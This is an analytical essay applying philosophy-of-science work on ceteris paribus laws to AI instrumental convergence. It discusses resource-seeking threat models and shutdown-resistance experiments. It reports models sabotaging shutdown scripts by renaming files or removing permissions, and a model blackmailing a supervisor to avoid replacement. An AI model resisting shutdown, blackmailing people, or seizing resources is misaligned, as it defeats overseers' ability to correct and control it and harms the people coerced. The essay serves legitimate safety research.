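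On one common view, an act promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, but it is hard to say what to compare that probability with. Comparing it with the probability if the agent does nothing fails, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to achieve a goal. In Sharadin's example, Artie will get a job at Princeton only if he does not follow up on his application. Comparing it with the probability if the agent does not perform the act also fails. Suppose Artie can secure the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean, and would write to the dean if he did not write to the chair. By this comparison, writing to the chair does not raise the probability of success, even though it guarantees him the job.

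Comparing the probability with what it was just before the act doesn't help either. Once Artie has the job, his chance of tenure is about 91%, mostly because he is likely to publish regularly. If he decides to publish only occasionally, his chance falls to 75%, so by this comparison the decision harms his prospects, even though never publishing would leave him with a chance of only 0.1%.

Sharadin favours a solution he developed with Finnur Dellsén, which treats promotion as a relation between two acts. Doing A *rather than B* promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. Anybody who says that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost every goal must therefore specify the alternative. If the alternative is acquiring no resources at all, the claim is plausible, but Sharadin does not find it alarming, because agents will rarely have to choose between everything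 and nothing. He suggests that guaranteeing every agent a basic income could even prevent such choices. If the alternative is acquiring moderate resources, the claim would be alarming, but he thinks it is false. Somebody who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and somebody who wants to be middle-class is more likely to succeed without the million.

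He reaches the same result on a rival view, where an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If a millionaire wants gum, giving him an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which he has bought it.

Bostrom's examples tend to be open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that Bostrom would have to show that most possible goals are open-ended. Like Gallow, he also distinguishes between having resources and pursuing them. Even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better to pursue a moderate amount, because pursuing an extreme amount is harder and can fail more disastrously.

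Sharadin's argument bears more on what an agent has reason to do than on what it would choose. An agent that maximises expected utility compares all its options at once, without needing a baseline. If seizing extreme levels of resources were the best option, it would choose that, however philosophers defined "promotes". But defenders of Bostrom would then have to show that it *is* the best option, and comparing it with doing nothing does not show that. The gum example is also less secure than it looks, because it requires the two probabilities to be exactly equal. A million dollars might pay for some insurance against finding the shop closed. The words "right now" in the goal leave little time to arrange this, but without them an agent that cared only about gum would have a reason to want the insurance.

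### Why no list is known to be complete

There are five reasons to doubt that a list of these exceptions would be complete, and the first is the variety of possible goals. For any strategy X, there is a goal that forbids X, and Thorstad's point about weights means that we also have to consider every combination of goals. Yudkowsky makes the set finite by considering only utility functions that a program of between 20 and 1,000 bits can express and that don't take too long to compute. Before he excludes the slow ones, there are close to 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, a number with 302 digits. He is willing to call X convergent if at least 90% of the remaining functions seem to favour it, so up to a tenth of them may be exceptions. Real systems may also have goals that take far more than 1,000 bits to express.

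Situations vary at least as much, and one can invent an exception for any instrumental goal by imagining another agent that punishes those who pursue it or rewards those who do not. Häggström's kidnapper demands that its captive change its goal, but it could equally have demanded that the captive stop collecting steel or switch itself off every night.

A condition that produces an exception in one architecture may not do so in another. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4, according to Thorstad. Anyone who tested GPT-5 and then listed "systems with instructions to allow shutdown" as an exception would have been wrong about Grok 4. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, but one model that resists despite the instruction is enough to show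 that the exception doesn't hold for all systems.

The agent's options are also uncertain, because a capable agent may find some that its designers did not foresee. Yudkowsky remarks that one would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know exactly where it would move. An unforeseen option outside X may create an exception nobody has listed, while one inside X may defeat a listed exception. Yudkowsky warns that designers who make an AI value its own off-switch may find that it creates successors without one.

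Finally, the exceptions themselves need qualifying. Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to acquire vast resources. Suppose an agent wants only to keep a button pressed, which takes very little, and its present plan gives a probability of 0.999 that the button stays pressed. By using the mass and energy of one more star, it might raise the probability to 0.9999, which cuts the risk of failure from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. If the agent cares about nothing else, that improvement justifies using the star. "Agents with modest goals" is therefore not an exception without further qualification, and similar complications are easy to find for other entries on the list.

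| Apparent exception | When the agent may pursue X after all |
|---|---|
| A modest goal | More resources make success slightly more likely |
| A goal that forbids one means | The goal permits another means of the same general kind |
| An impact penalty | The goal has no limit, and progress towards it outweighs the penalty |
| A threat from a stronger agent | The weaker agent can first gather the means to resist |
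| A lack of self-understanding | Training rewards habits that bring in more computing power |

Yudkowsky gives the case of a system that lacks self-understanding, in that it does not represent itself as a program. Programmers might add computing power to it. If the system then does better at its goals, training may reinforce whatever it did before the upgrade, and it could come to act much like an agent that seeks computing power on purpose.

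These considerations do not prove that a complete list is impossible. A short list can cover infinitely many cases, as the single entry "goals that forbid X" does. The variety of goals, situations, architectures and options rules out listing exceptions case by case, but not necessarily by kind. Exceptions to the exceptions are a more serious obstacle, because they show that a listed kind can include agents that still pursue X. One can keep adding qualifications to exclude those agents, but, as with the hammering on Lange's heated bar, the qualifications tend to rely on the outcome that the list was meant to predict.

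### One condition for every exception

There is a good reply to all this. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a single comparison covers every exception, much as Hempel's total-force equation covers every force on a double star. Let E[U | S, π] be the expected utility of policy π in situation S, and define

V(X) = the highest value of E[U | S, π] for any π in X

V(¬X) = the highest value of E[U | S, π] for any π outside X

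The agent pursues X if V(X) > V(¬X) and does not if V(X) < V(¬X). Arbital has nearly the same inequality but uses "argmax", which strictly speaking gives the best policy, not its value.

Suppose a chess program's best line of play that keeps a pawn gives a 60% chance of checkmate, and its best line that sacrifices the pawn gives 70%. If X is keeping the pawn, V(X) is 0.6 and V(¬X) is 0.7, so the program sacrifices it. For the button-presser, if X is using another star, V(X) is 0.9999 and V(¬X) is 0.999, so it uses the star. A goal that forbids X lowers V(X), and a reward for avoiding X raises V(¬X). The comparison also handles exceptions to exceptions, because it already includes everything that matters to the agent.

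The condition has some qualifications. If the two values are equal, the agent may do either. There must also be a best policy. If every plan had a slightly better one that used one more joule, no plan would be the best, so one has to assume that reachable energy is limited. More importantly, the condition applies only to agents that maximise expected utility. The exceptions that come from the agent itself therefore remain, because someone still has to find out whether a given system is a maximiser. The condition also assumes that the agent ranks policies by its present utility function, which settles the dispute about Marian by stipulation.

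Within those limits, the condition is as exact as Hempel's equation and just as hard to use. V(¬X) is the value of the best of all policies outside X, so a designer who overlooks one good policy may get the comparison backwards, much as astronomers got the orbit of Uranus wrong when they didn't know about Neptune. If the designer knew every policy and its value, they would already know which one the agent would choose and whether it belonged to X, so they wouldn't need a theory of convergence.

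We can sometimes show that V(X) is greater than V(¬X) without knowing the value of every policy. It is enough to find one policy in X whose value exceeds an upper limit on the value of all policies outside X. Yudkowsky argues in roughly this way. If a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading through space and using all the matter it reached, we should expect it to do something else only if the alternative seemed to yield even more. He thinks a strategy of acquiring no further resources is unlikely to yield more paperclips.

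For paperclips, physics can supply the upper limit. An agent that never acquires more than a tonne of steel cannot make more than about a million one-gram paperclips, however ingenious it is, and we can know this without listing its options. The exact condition can therefore support a prediction here, but the limit covers only the paperclips that the agent makes itself. If a more powerful AI offered to make far more on the agent's behalf, provided the agent acquired nothing, the agent would do better to accept. Yudkowsky describes his maximiser as "initially unopposed", which rules out rivals but not benefactors, so even this argument needs an added condition about who else is present. For goals that do not use up matter in proportion to their success, such as keeping a wall blue, it may be hard to find a useful limit at all.

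### The special-case clause and the defence of Newton

Yudkowsky's special-case clause states the exact condition and leads to the falsity-or-emptiness dilemma. The claim that every capable agent pursues X is false without the clause, as the milk agent shows. Adding the clause makes the claim true of any maximiser that has a best policy, whatever X is. But it is equally true that such an agent *avoids* X unless a strategy in X is at least as good, so a designer who accepts both statements learns nothing about whether to expect X.

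The comparison of V(X) with V(¬X) is definite, so this is not quite the emptiness Lange had in mind. People can disagree about which value is higher for a particular agent in a particular situation, and they can look for evidence. Only the general statement that a maximiser takes the better option is trivial, and Yudkowsky's claim about most goals goes beyond it.

Earman and Roberts defended Newton by arguing that a proviso belongs to the application of a law and not to the law itself. One could try to defend instrumental convergence in the same way. The law would be that maximisers choose the best policy available, and the prediction that a particular agent will gather resources would be an application of it. If the agent did something else, such as giving up a resource as a chess player sacrifices a pawn, this would show only that whoever made the prediction had overlooked an option or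 misjudged its value.

The defence works for the principle that maximisers choose the best policy, but that principle does not mention resources, shutdown or anything else that worries designers. Newton's theory, by contrast, includes a law specifically about gravity. Everything distinctive about instrumental convergence would be in the principle's applications, which still need provisos.

A defender might instead treat convergence as something like a component force, which is present even when other forces outweigh it. An unfinished editorial note at the end of Arbital's article suggests distinguishing convergent *pressure* from a convergent *decision*. On this reading, a chess program is always under some pressure to keep its pawns, and it sacrifices one only when something else matters more. But Sharadin's example of a person who wants to be middle-class is an exception even to a claim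 about pressure, because that goal creates no pressure towards great wealth and some pressure away from it.

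## Can an open-ended hedge still say something definite?

Nobody has a complete list of exceptions to the law of demand, yet economists treat it as a claim that evidence can support or undermine. Philosophers have offered two main explanations of how this is possible. One is that anyone who states the law with a hedge promises to explain each failure when it turns up. The other is that people trained in a field already know what counts as interference, so nobody needs to write it down. These philosophers were writing about chemistry, ecology and the mind, not AI, but their explanations might also work for instrumental convergence, which has an open list of exceptions too.

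### Promising to explain each failure

The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed that a science often has no terms for its own exceptions. Psychology, for instance, has none for a stroke that keeps someone from acting on a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor saw no reason to doubt that a lower-level science could supply the missing condition, which he called a *completer*.

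The simplest proposal is that "psychological state A leads to behaviour B, other things being equal" is true if every brain state that realises A in someone has a completer. A completer is a further condition that guarantees B together with the brain state, when neither guarantees B alone. Schiffer objected that brains can realise a mental state in so many ways that some of these brain states will probably have no completer. Fodor then allowed for those cases, provided that the brain state has completers in many other laws about A.

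This counts too many laws as true. Mott (1992) pointed out that it would include "if a person is thirsty, she will eat salt", because even if no brain state that realises thirst has a completer that makes people eat salt, those states have completers for plenty of other laws about thirst. One can block the example by requiring completers for enough of the brain states, but Fodor's account still covers only what makes a hedged law true. It doesn't help anyone decide whether a prediction failed because a completer was missing or because the law was wrong.

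Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) addressed that problem. They compared a *ceteris paribus* clause to a cheque. Whoever asserts the law promises that, for each failure, there is an explanation that does not depend on the law itself. If there is no such explanation, the cheque was worthless from the start. As Earman and Roberts set out the proposal, "A leads to B, other things being equal" is true and not empty if it meets three conditions:

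1. A and B are properties of the sort that can appear in laws.
2. Whenever A occurs, either B occurs too or some independent factor explains why it does not.
3. In at least one actual case, either the law helps to explain B or an independent factor explains its absence.

A factor is independent if it also explains something else, and that other thing neither follows logically from the absence of B nor depends causally on it. A magnet that keeps an overloaded thread from breaking is independent because it will also deflect a compass. A mysterious strength that appears only when this thread fails to break explains nothing else, so it isn't independent. The urgency of the goal in Gallow's milk agent example is clearly independent, since it explains why the agent doesn't hoard resources and would also explain why it takes the shortest route to the shop.

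These conditions are far too easy to meet. Earman and Roberts consider the supposed law that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A glass marble doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. The same is plausibly true of every other sphere that fails to conduct. The "law" therefore meets the conditions, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. One could add a condition that A must be relevant to B, but Earman and Roberts think we understand this kind of relevance through our notion of a law, so the account would risk being circular.

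Gerhard Schurz proved a more general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. On Pietroski and Rey's conditions, the hedged law amounts to little more than the claim that for every A, there is some further condition C such that either everything that is both A and C is B, or nothing that is both is B. This means that something always determines whether B occurs. That claim is too strong where chance is involved. Everywhere else it is too weak, because it does not connect A with B. Schurz shows that "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" would count as true, other things being equal. James Woodward's example is "all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared", which would count as true for any value of *n*. He raises a similar objection to Fodor.

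Absurd convergence claims can pass this test too. One example is "Other things being equal, capable agents learn Latin." Any capable agent that does not learn Latin presumably has goals or a training history that explain the omission, along with much else that it does. "Capable agents give their resources away", the opposite of the usual claim that they acquire resources, also passes. Independent explanations are easy to find because an agent's goal helps to explain so much of its behaviour. If a convergence claim and its opposite both pass the test, passing is no reason to believe either.

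Schurz's point about chance also applies to language models, which usually generate text partly at random. Given the same prompt, a model may comply with a shutdown request in one run and not in the next, and the random draw may be the only explanation for the difference.

These objections show that independent explanations are not *enough* to give a hedged law content. There is still reason to ask for them, because an excuse is poor if the only evidence for it is the failure it excuses.

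### Millikan's oil drops

Hempel describes when scientists may blame a disturbing factor for a failed prediction. The theory should already have strong support, and there should be no specific reason to doubt the stated facts of the case. The scientist then proposes a disturbing factor in the theory's own terms, adds it to her description and calculates again. If the new prediction succeeds, she has grounds for thinking the proviso was false. Astronomers did this before Neptune was discovered, when they conjectured that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

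Sometimes, though, scientists blame a disturbance that nobody ever identifies. Robert Millikan measured how fast small charged oil drops rose and sank between two charged metal plates, and used these speeds to calculate the charge on each drop. He found that every charge was a whole-number multiple of a minimum charge, *e*, and took this as evidence that electricity comes in indivisible units. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found charges that were not multiples of *e*, many of them considerably smaller than *e*. He concluded that Millikan's theory was wrong.

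Millikan replied that dust might have settled on the drops, that some of the oil might have evaporated, or that a run-down battery might have weakened the electric field. Ehrenhaft repeated his experiments, took great care to exclude such factors, and still got the deviant results. Nobody ever fully established why. But his results were not generally reproducible, while Millikan's ideas held up in quite different applications. Physicists gradually stopped paying attention to Ehrenhaft, and Millikan won the Nobel prize.

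Millikan therefore never explained all the failures, and physicists accepted his theory anyway. They seem to have been right. His suggestions were at least specific enough for Ehrenhaft to try to rule them out, and the theory had much support that did not come from oil drops. A theory can survive a few unexplained failures if it has that much other support, but not if its only support is the disputed experiment.

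Hempel also mentions the historian Gerald Holton's finding that Millikan's laboratory diaries contain several sets of his own deviant measurements that he did not publish. Millikan attributed them to disturbing factors, sometimes without guessing what the factor was. Someone who read only the diaries might reasonably suspect him of discarding the measurements because they gave the wrong answer. Later evidence vindicated the theory, but it doesn't follow that he had good grounds for each omission at the time.

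Hempel accepts that scientists cannot blame unspecified disturbances as a general policy, because a theory protected this way could no longer predict or explain anything. He thinks that in settled periods they look only for factors that some accepted theory recognises. If a prediction in mechanics fails, they check for friction or magnetism but not for telekinesis, since no accepted theory specifies when telekinesis would operate and nobody could check whether it had. The list of recognised factors can still grow, as it did when physicists came to acknowledge a new kind of radiation after Wilhelm Röntgen found that a photographic plate had blackened inside a closed drawer.

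### Knowing what counts as interference

Lange accepts that a hedge such as "in the absence of disturbing factors" relies on unwritten knowledge, but he denies that this makes it empty. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that somebody can always apply a rule to a new case in an unexpected way. We could add a second rule about how to apply the first, but somebody could misinterpret that one too. If a law had to be intelligible to a reader with no background knowledge, no law would qualify, whether or not it mentioned disturbing factors. A physicist who predicts the expansion of a metal bar doesn't have to add that nobody is hammering on it, because her listeners already know.

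Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, illustrates this with the chemical law that any compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby, which consists of aluminium, oxygen and chromium, is an exception. Its chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random, so the amount of chromium per unit of oxygen can differ between samples by a factor of five. Polyoxyethylene is another, because its molecules are chains of variable length and the ends make up a larger share of a short chain's mass. A chemist could therefore say that the law holds "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that".

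Chemists can apply this clause, vague as it sounds, because they know why these two substances break the law and can argue about whether a third resembles them. Replacing the examples with "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer" would add less precision than it seems to, because students learn what a network solid is from examples such as ruby. The revised clause would also leave out DNA, which is not a network solid and, Lange argues, not strictly a polymer either, since its subunits are not all the same. The original clause covers DNA because DNA varies in composition for the same reasons as the two examples: certain subunits can replace others at random, and a molecule can have any length.

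Lange also denies that scientists have to know every disturbing factor. Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant. Its discoverers did not know that the size of the molecules, the forces between them and the shape of the container all cause small deviations. According to Lange, they needed to know only about factors that occur often enough, and cause large enough deviations, to make the law unreliable for their purposes, and could neglect the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a comet that destroys all life on earth just after the supply of some commodity has increased. The price will not fall as economists would predict, but such comets are too rare for economists to need to list them.

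A factor can also fall outside the purposes of the field altogether. Ecologists who study islands have proposed the law

S = c · Aᶻ

where S is the number of species of some group that an island supports in the long run, A is its area, and c and z are positive constants for that group of species and islands. A large island is a bigger target for stray animals and can support larger populations, which are less likely to die out by chance. A small island near the mainland may nevertheless have more species than a large one far away, so the hedge has to cover distance. It doesn't have to cover what would have happened if the earth had no magnetic field. Cosmic rays might then have prevented life from arising, and S would have been zero on every island, but that is not a possibility that island ecologists study. Lange adds that whether their field has any laws at all is still an open scientific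 question.

His example of a hedge without content comes from a runner, Jones, who claims that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. When he fails, he explains that his claim did not cover muddy tracks, days when he has hurt his leg, or anything like that. He then fails on a dry track and in good health, and explains that it was the third Sunday in March, which he considers relevantly similar to mud. Clearly, he hasn't committed himself to anything. The chemist differs from Jones because she can argue that DNA is like ruby without first finding out whether its proportions vary, whereas he decides what is like mud only after he has failed.

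Earman and Roberts doubt that this is enough. Astrologers also claim that only trained practitioners know when the stars determine a person's character. Earman and Roberts ask what prevents a whole scientific community from tacitly changing what counts as interference whenever new data come in. They would rule this out by requiring scientists to state the law's content before anyone tests it. They also reject the argument from Wittgenstein. The statement that an apple is red is complete without an exception for somebody having painted it green, even though nobody could write down all the rules for using the word "red".

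Lange replies that explicit wording would not guarantee honesty either. Chemists who had written "unless the compound is a polymer" could declare DNA a polymer when they came across it. Others could object that the standard examples of polymers consist of many identical units, and they could give the same kind of reason if the original clause had been vague. Lange is right that writing a hedge down does not stop people from reinterpreting it, but it does make the reinterpretation easier for outsiders to notice. Earman and Roberts can reasonably want that when outsiders do not share a field's background understanding.

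### A dispute over shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in order to finish their task. This looks like instrumental convergence, as with Omohundro's chess robot. In a follow-up, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a drive to survive.

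In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the experiment, a model is told to request tasks one at a time until it receives the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. When it requests the third task, it is told that its next request will shut it down. If it makes that request, it will never submit its answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda count a model as failing to comply if it does anything other than immediately make the next request. Thorstad describes Palisade as measuring whether a model managed to answer further questions.

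| What the instructions said about shutdown | Palisade: model resisted (figures from Thorstad) | Rajamanoharan and Nanda: Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about complying | 88% to 95% (o3, GPT-5, Grok 4) | 93% |
| Comply if a shutdown comes | 0% (GPT-5), 2% (o3), 72% (Grok 4) | 16% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | 67% (Grok 4) | – |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 2% (Grok 4) | 0% |
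| The same, and a newer model will replace you | – | 0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The 93% includes runs in which Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save its work, as a conscientious employee might, and runs in which it only looked at the files. But some of the 16% is harder to excuse, because Gemini had been warned and told to comply, and it sometimes tried to rename a file or remove the permission that the shutdown script needed to run.

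Rajamanoharan and Nanda based their hypothesis on the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. In the runs with an advance warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. It also often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle, in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of the smaller number of failures with one. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions to make clear that shutdown came first, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced. With the new instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

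However, they changed two things at once. They had noticed Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so they also instructed it to keep requesting tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply rather than from settling which instruction took priority. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% for 1,000 runs, or about 0.6% for 500. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment.

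A control experiment used the original instructions, but the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models always complied. This counts against the idea that the models value survival for its own sake, at least strongly enough to act on it here. The result is consistent with instrumental convergence, which gives a model no reason to avoid shutdown once its task is over.

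One commenter on the post made a related objection, that the models do work out that avoiding shutdown would help them but put explicit instructions first. Developers can patch each bad behaviour in the prompt, he argued, but an instruction not to resist shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government. A co-author replied by distinguishing "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a "general" tendency, learned in training, to preserve itself. He thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind explained all the results. The commenter did not accept the distinction, because the danger would be much the same if a model worked out afresh in every conversation that survival was useful.

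They disagreed mainly about control. The author thought that if developers can set a model's goals in each conversation, they can also give it constraints that override those goals, which would make the worst dangers much easier to avoid. But he agreed with another commenter's suggestion that telling the model to obey the user's intent would not by itself stop the resistance. He explained that in such a strange situation, the model does not know what the user intends.

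Palisade's researchers also did not have to claim that the models wanted to survive. One of them later wrote that he and Nanda agreed that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete tasks. They still disagreed about how far the experiment supports wider conclusions.

### Which explanations had independent evidence

Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that the resistance occurs by reproducing it with Palisade's original instructions, then eliminated it with their own. Outsiders can attempt the experiment too. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a project from a December 2025 programme that set out to replicate it within a week.

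Rajamanoharan and Nanda arrived at their explanation by looking through runs that had already gone wrong. But they then tested it, roughly as astronomers did with Uranus. They named a disturbing factor, changed the setup to remove it and found that the behaviour changed as they expected. They had developed the wording on Gemini, so using the same wording on o3 and o4-mini was a further check. For these three models, there is good evidence that instructions made the difference.

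It is weaker where clearer instructions did not work. Palisade also tried clarifying its prompts and still found some resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's prompts in their own environment, found them less effective than their own, and took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. They may be right, but if the only sign that an instruction is unclear is that a model disobeys it, "models comply when instructions are clear" becomes another version of the runner's claim. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and it is hard to see what is ambiguous about that. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4. To show that ambiguity caused this resistance, somebody would need a measure of clarity that doesn't depend on what the model does, such as ratings of the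 prompts by people who have not seen the results.

The commenter's explanation has a similar gap. If a model complies because obedience outweighs its interest in continuing, the runs where it complies should show some trace of that interest. For example, the model might mention the unfinished task in its written reasoning before deciding to comply. The commenter offered no such evidence. He relied on the general argument that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, but the experiment was supposed to test that argument.

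Pietroski and Rey's conditions do not settle the matter, because two opposing claims can both meet them. One could claim that models resist shutdown, other things being equal, and explain each case of compliance by an explicit instruction, or claim that models comply, other things being equal, and explain each case of resistance by a conflict between instructions. Anyone can read the instructions in the prompt, and they explain much else that the model does, so both explanations are independent in the required sense, and the data do not determine which behaviour to call normal.

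To decide between them, researchers would have to remove the instructions that each side cites and see what behavior remains. Anthropic did something close to this in an experiment that Thorstad mentions. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Another commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quoted Anthropic's report of a later variation, in which most models still resorted to blackmail even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement model shared their priorities.

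That result is hard to explain by a conflict between instructions, so it is some evidence of a more general tendency. But Anthropic could not identify the cause. Some models distrusted the assurance about their replacement, some reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup.

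### Whether AI research has enough shared background

Lange's account requires people in a field to roughly agree about what a new case resembles, and in the shutdown dispute they did not. One commenter compared the warned model to someone taking a maths quiz who agrees to let a stranger take her pen and then hides it. By that comparison, resistance is strange even if the instructions were imperfect. One of the authors compared the model instead to a player in an escape room who has just found the key when a voice announces that taking it will end the game. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle. The experiment is a fair test if the quiz is the right comparison, but if the escape room is, the whole setup was a disturbing factor.

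A chemist choosing between two such comparisons could ask which one shares the mechanism that makes ruby or polyoxyethylene an exception. AI researchers have fewer settled cases, and they rarely know the mechanism. They can see that a particular sentence in the prompt stops o3 from resisting and has much less effect on Grok 4, but they can't tell which other models resemble Grok 4 in this respect. A new architecture may, like DNA, fit none of the existing labels, and researchers may not understand the earlier cases well enough to classify it.

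The basic terms are unsettled too. Hempel points out that 250 years ago, scientists might have predicted how heat would behave with the proviso that nothing else affected the flow of caloric, a fluid they believed heat consisted of. Since caloric does not exist, the proviso had no proper content. Thorstad notes that some philosophers question whether artificial agents maximise goals at all. If a language model has no stable final goal, asking what interferes with its pursuit of that goal may be the same kind of mistake.

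Even so, AI researchers are better off than Jones. Everyone in the shutdown dispute thought that the unfinished task and the wording of the instructions were relevant, and nobody proposed an arbitrary factor such as the day of the week. Researchers could also predict the effect of a new prompt, run it a thousand times and publish the results, which astronomers and island ecologists can seldom do. For a narrow question, such as how current models respond to a shutdown notice in the middle of a task, AI researchers may soon have as much shared understanding as Lange requires. That understanding would not automatically extend to a claim about almost all capable agents, including kinds that nobody has built.

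Lange's tests are also less helpful when the purpose is safety. Whether an exception is negligible depends on how often it occurs and how much harm it does. An economist can ignore comet strikes because they are so rare, but a designer who expects a model to allow shutdown cannot dismiss rare failures so easily. At a 2% failure rate, a service that received a million shutdown requests a year would have 20,000 failures. These would do no harm in a maths test, and Thorstad stresses that Palisade's task involved no significant harm, but one failure might be too many in a system that controlled something dangerous. The hedge on "models allow shutdown" therefore has to cover rarer factors for such a system than for a maths test, and researchers are least likely to have seen those factors.

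The test of a field's purposes raises a different difficulty, because AI designers can't set deliberate interference aside as other fields can. Lange can exclude it from the law about islands because ecologists want to know how species spread without it. Woodward makes a similar observation about economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Drugs or brain surgery could make a selfish person generous and so upset the standard theory of how people respond to prices, but economists don't worry about this because few customers have had such treatment. AI designers, however, routinely change what a system values or how it reasons, and some do so to stop it from resisting shutdown or gathering resources. They want to know whether convergence will survive those changes, so if the hedge excluded deliberate interference, the claim would no longer cover the systems they are building.

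## Claims about tendencies or about most goals, which need no list

A defender of instrumental convergence can avoid listing exceptions by claiming only that every capable agent has some tendency towards X, even if other things often outweigh it, or that most goals favour X. A single agent that doesn't pursue X refutes neither claim. But to predict a system's behaviour from the first claim, a designer has to know how that tendency combines with the system's other tendencies, and to predict it from the second, she has to know how likely each goal is.

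### A pull that is always present

In an 1836 essay on the method of economics, John Stuart Mill considered the objection that a balloon is an exception to the law that heavy bodies fall. He answered that the law, properly stated, is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall. The balloon has this tendency too, but the air holds it up. Stated this way, the law has no exceptions, because it doesn't imply that the balloon will come down. Nancy Cartwright, who had earlier denied that component forces are real, defended a similar view of causes in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989). She argued that scientific laws describe capacities, which things carry with them from one situation to another, as aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches even when it doesn't work.

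On this reading of instrumental convergence, an agent that accepts shutdown still has some pull towards staying on, but something else outweighs it. Omohundro's word "tendencies" suggests this reading, but his original hedge doesn't quite fit it, because he described drives as present *unless* something counteracts them. Mill's tendencies are still present when something counteracts them.

If the pull is real, it should affect what an agent would accept or give up. An agent with a pull towards resources would presumably take some if it had to give up nothing for them, not even time. But Gallow's milk agent would gain nothing from a warehouse of steel, even on those terms, so it seems to have no pull towards steel. A defender could reply that *most* agents have the pull, but the tendency reading then depends on the majority reading.

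Even where agents have a pull towards X, predicting their behaviour requires a rule for combining that pull with others. Without such a rule, the claim that they have the pull is compatible with anything they do. In mechanics, the rule is to add the forces, taking account of their directions. Mill knew that other causes don't combine by simple addition. For example, we can't work out the properties of water by adding those of hydrogen and oxygen.

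Expected utility seems to supply the rule. Suppose an agent has two final goals, with utility functions U₁ and U₂ and weights w₁ and w₂. For any policy π,

E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | π] = w₁E[U₁ | π] + w₂E[U₂ | π]

The values of a policy therefore add up much as forces do. The pulls towards X do not. Let the pull be the value of the best policy in X minus the value of the best policy outside it, which is the comparison behind the exact best-policy condition. Suppose X is seizing more land, and an agent that wants both paperclips and diamonds has three plans:

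| Plan | Value for paperclips | Value for diamonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize land for a paperclip factory | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Seize land for a diamond factory | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Make both in the existing workshop | 8 | 8 | 16 |

An agent that wanted only paperclips would seize land, because that scores 10 and staying in its workshop scores 8. An agent that wanted only diamonds would seize land for the same reason. But an agent that wants both equally does best to stay in its workshop. Two goals that would each lead an agent to seize land can therefore lead it to avoid doing so when combined, whereas two forces that point north always add up to a force that points north.

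Expected utility therefore provides a rule, but the rule applies to complete policies. A designer who knew only that each of her system's goals favoured seizing land couldn't use it to predict what the system would do, because she would also need to know how much weight the system gives each goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He admits that he occasionally bends these scruples, so the usefulness of money has some effect on his behaviour, but not enough to make him do anything that would worry people.

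### What "most goals" could mean

The majority reading doesn't require every agent to have a pull towards X. Yudkowsky's test on Arbital, which counts usable utility functions of 20 to 1,000 bits, requires only that at least 90% of them favour X, a threshold he calls arbitrary. Whether 90% would favour X is judged by intuition, not by running the programs.

The share of goals that favour X could depend on how one counts the programs. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so before Yudkowsky removes the unusable ones, about half are exactly 1,000 bits long and 99.9% have at least 991 bits. He wants to cover compactly describable goals, but counting every program equally gives nearly all the weight to the longest ones. This is partly offset because one can pad a short program with idle instructions, so a simple goal may appear many times in the count. But one could also halve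 a program's weight for each extra bit, and then all the 20-bit programs together would count for as much as all the 1,000-bit ones.

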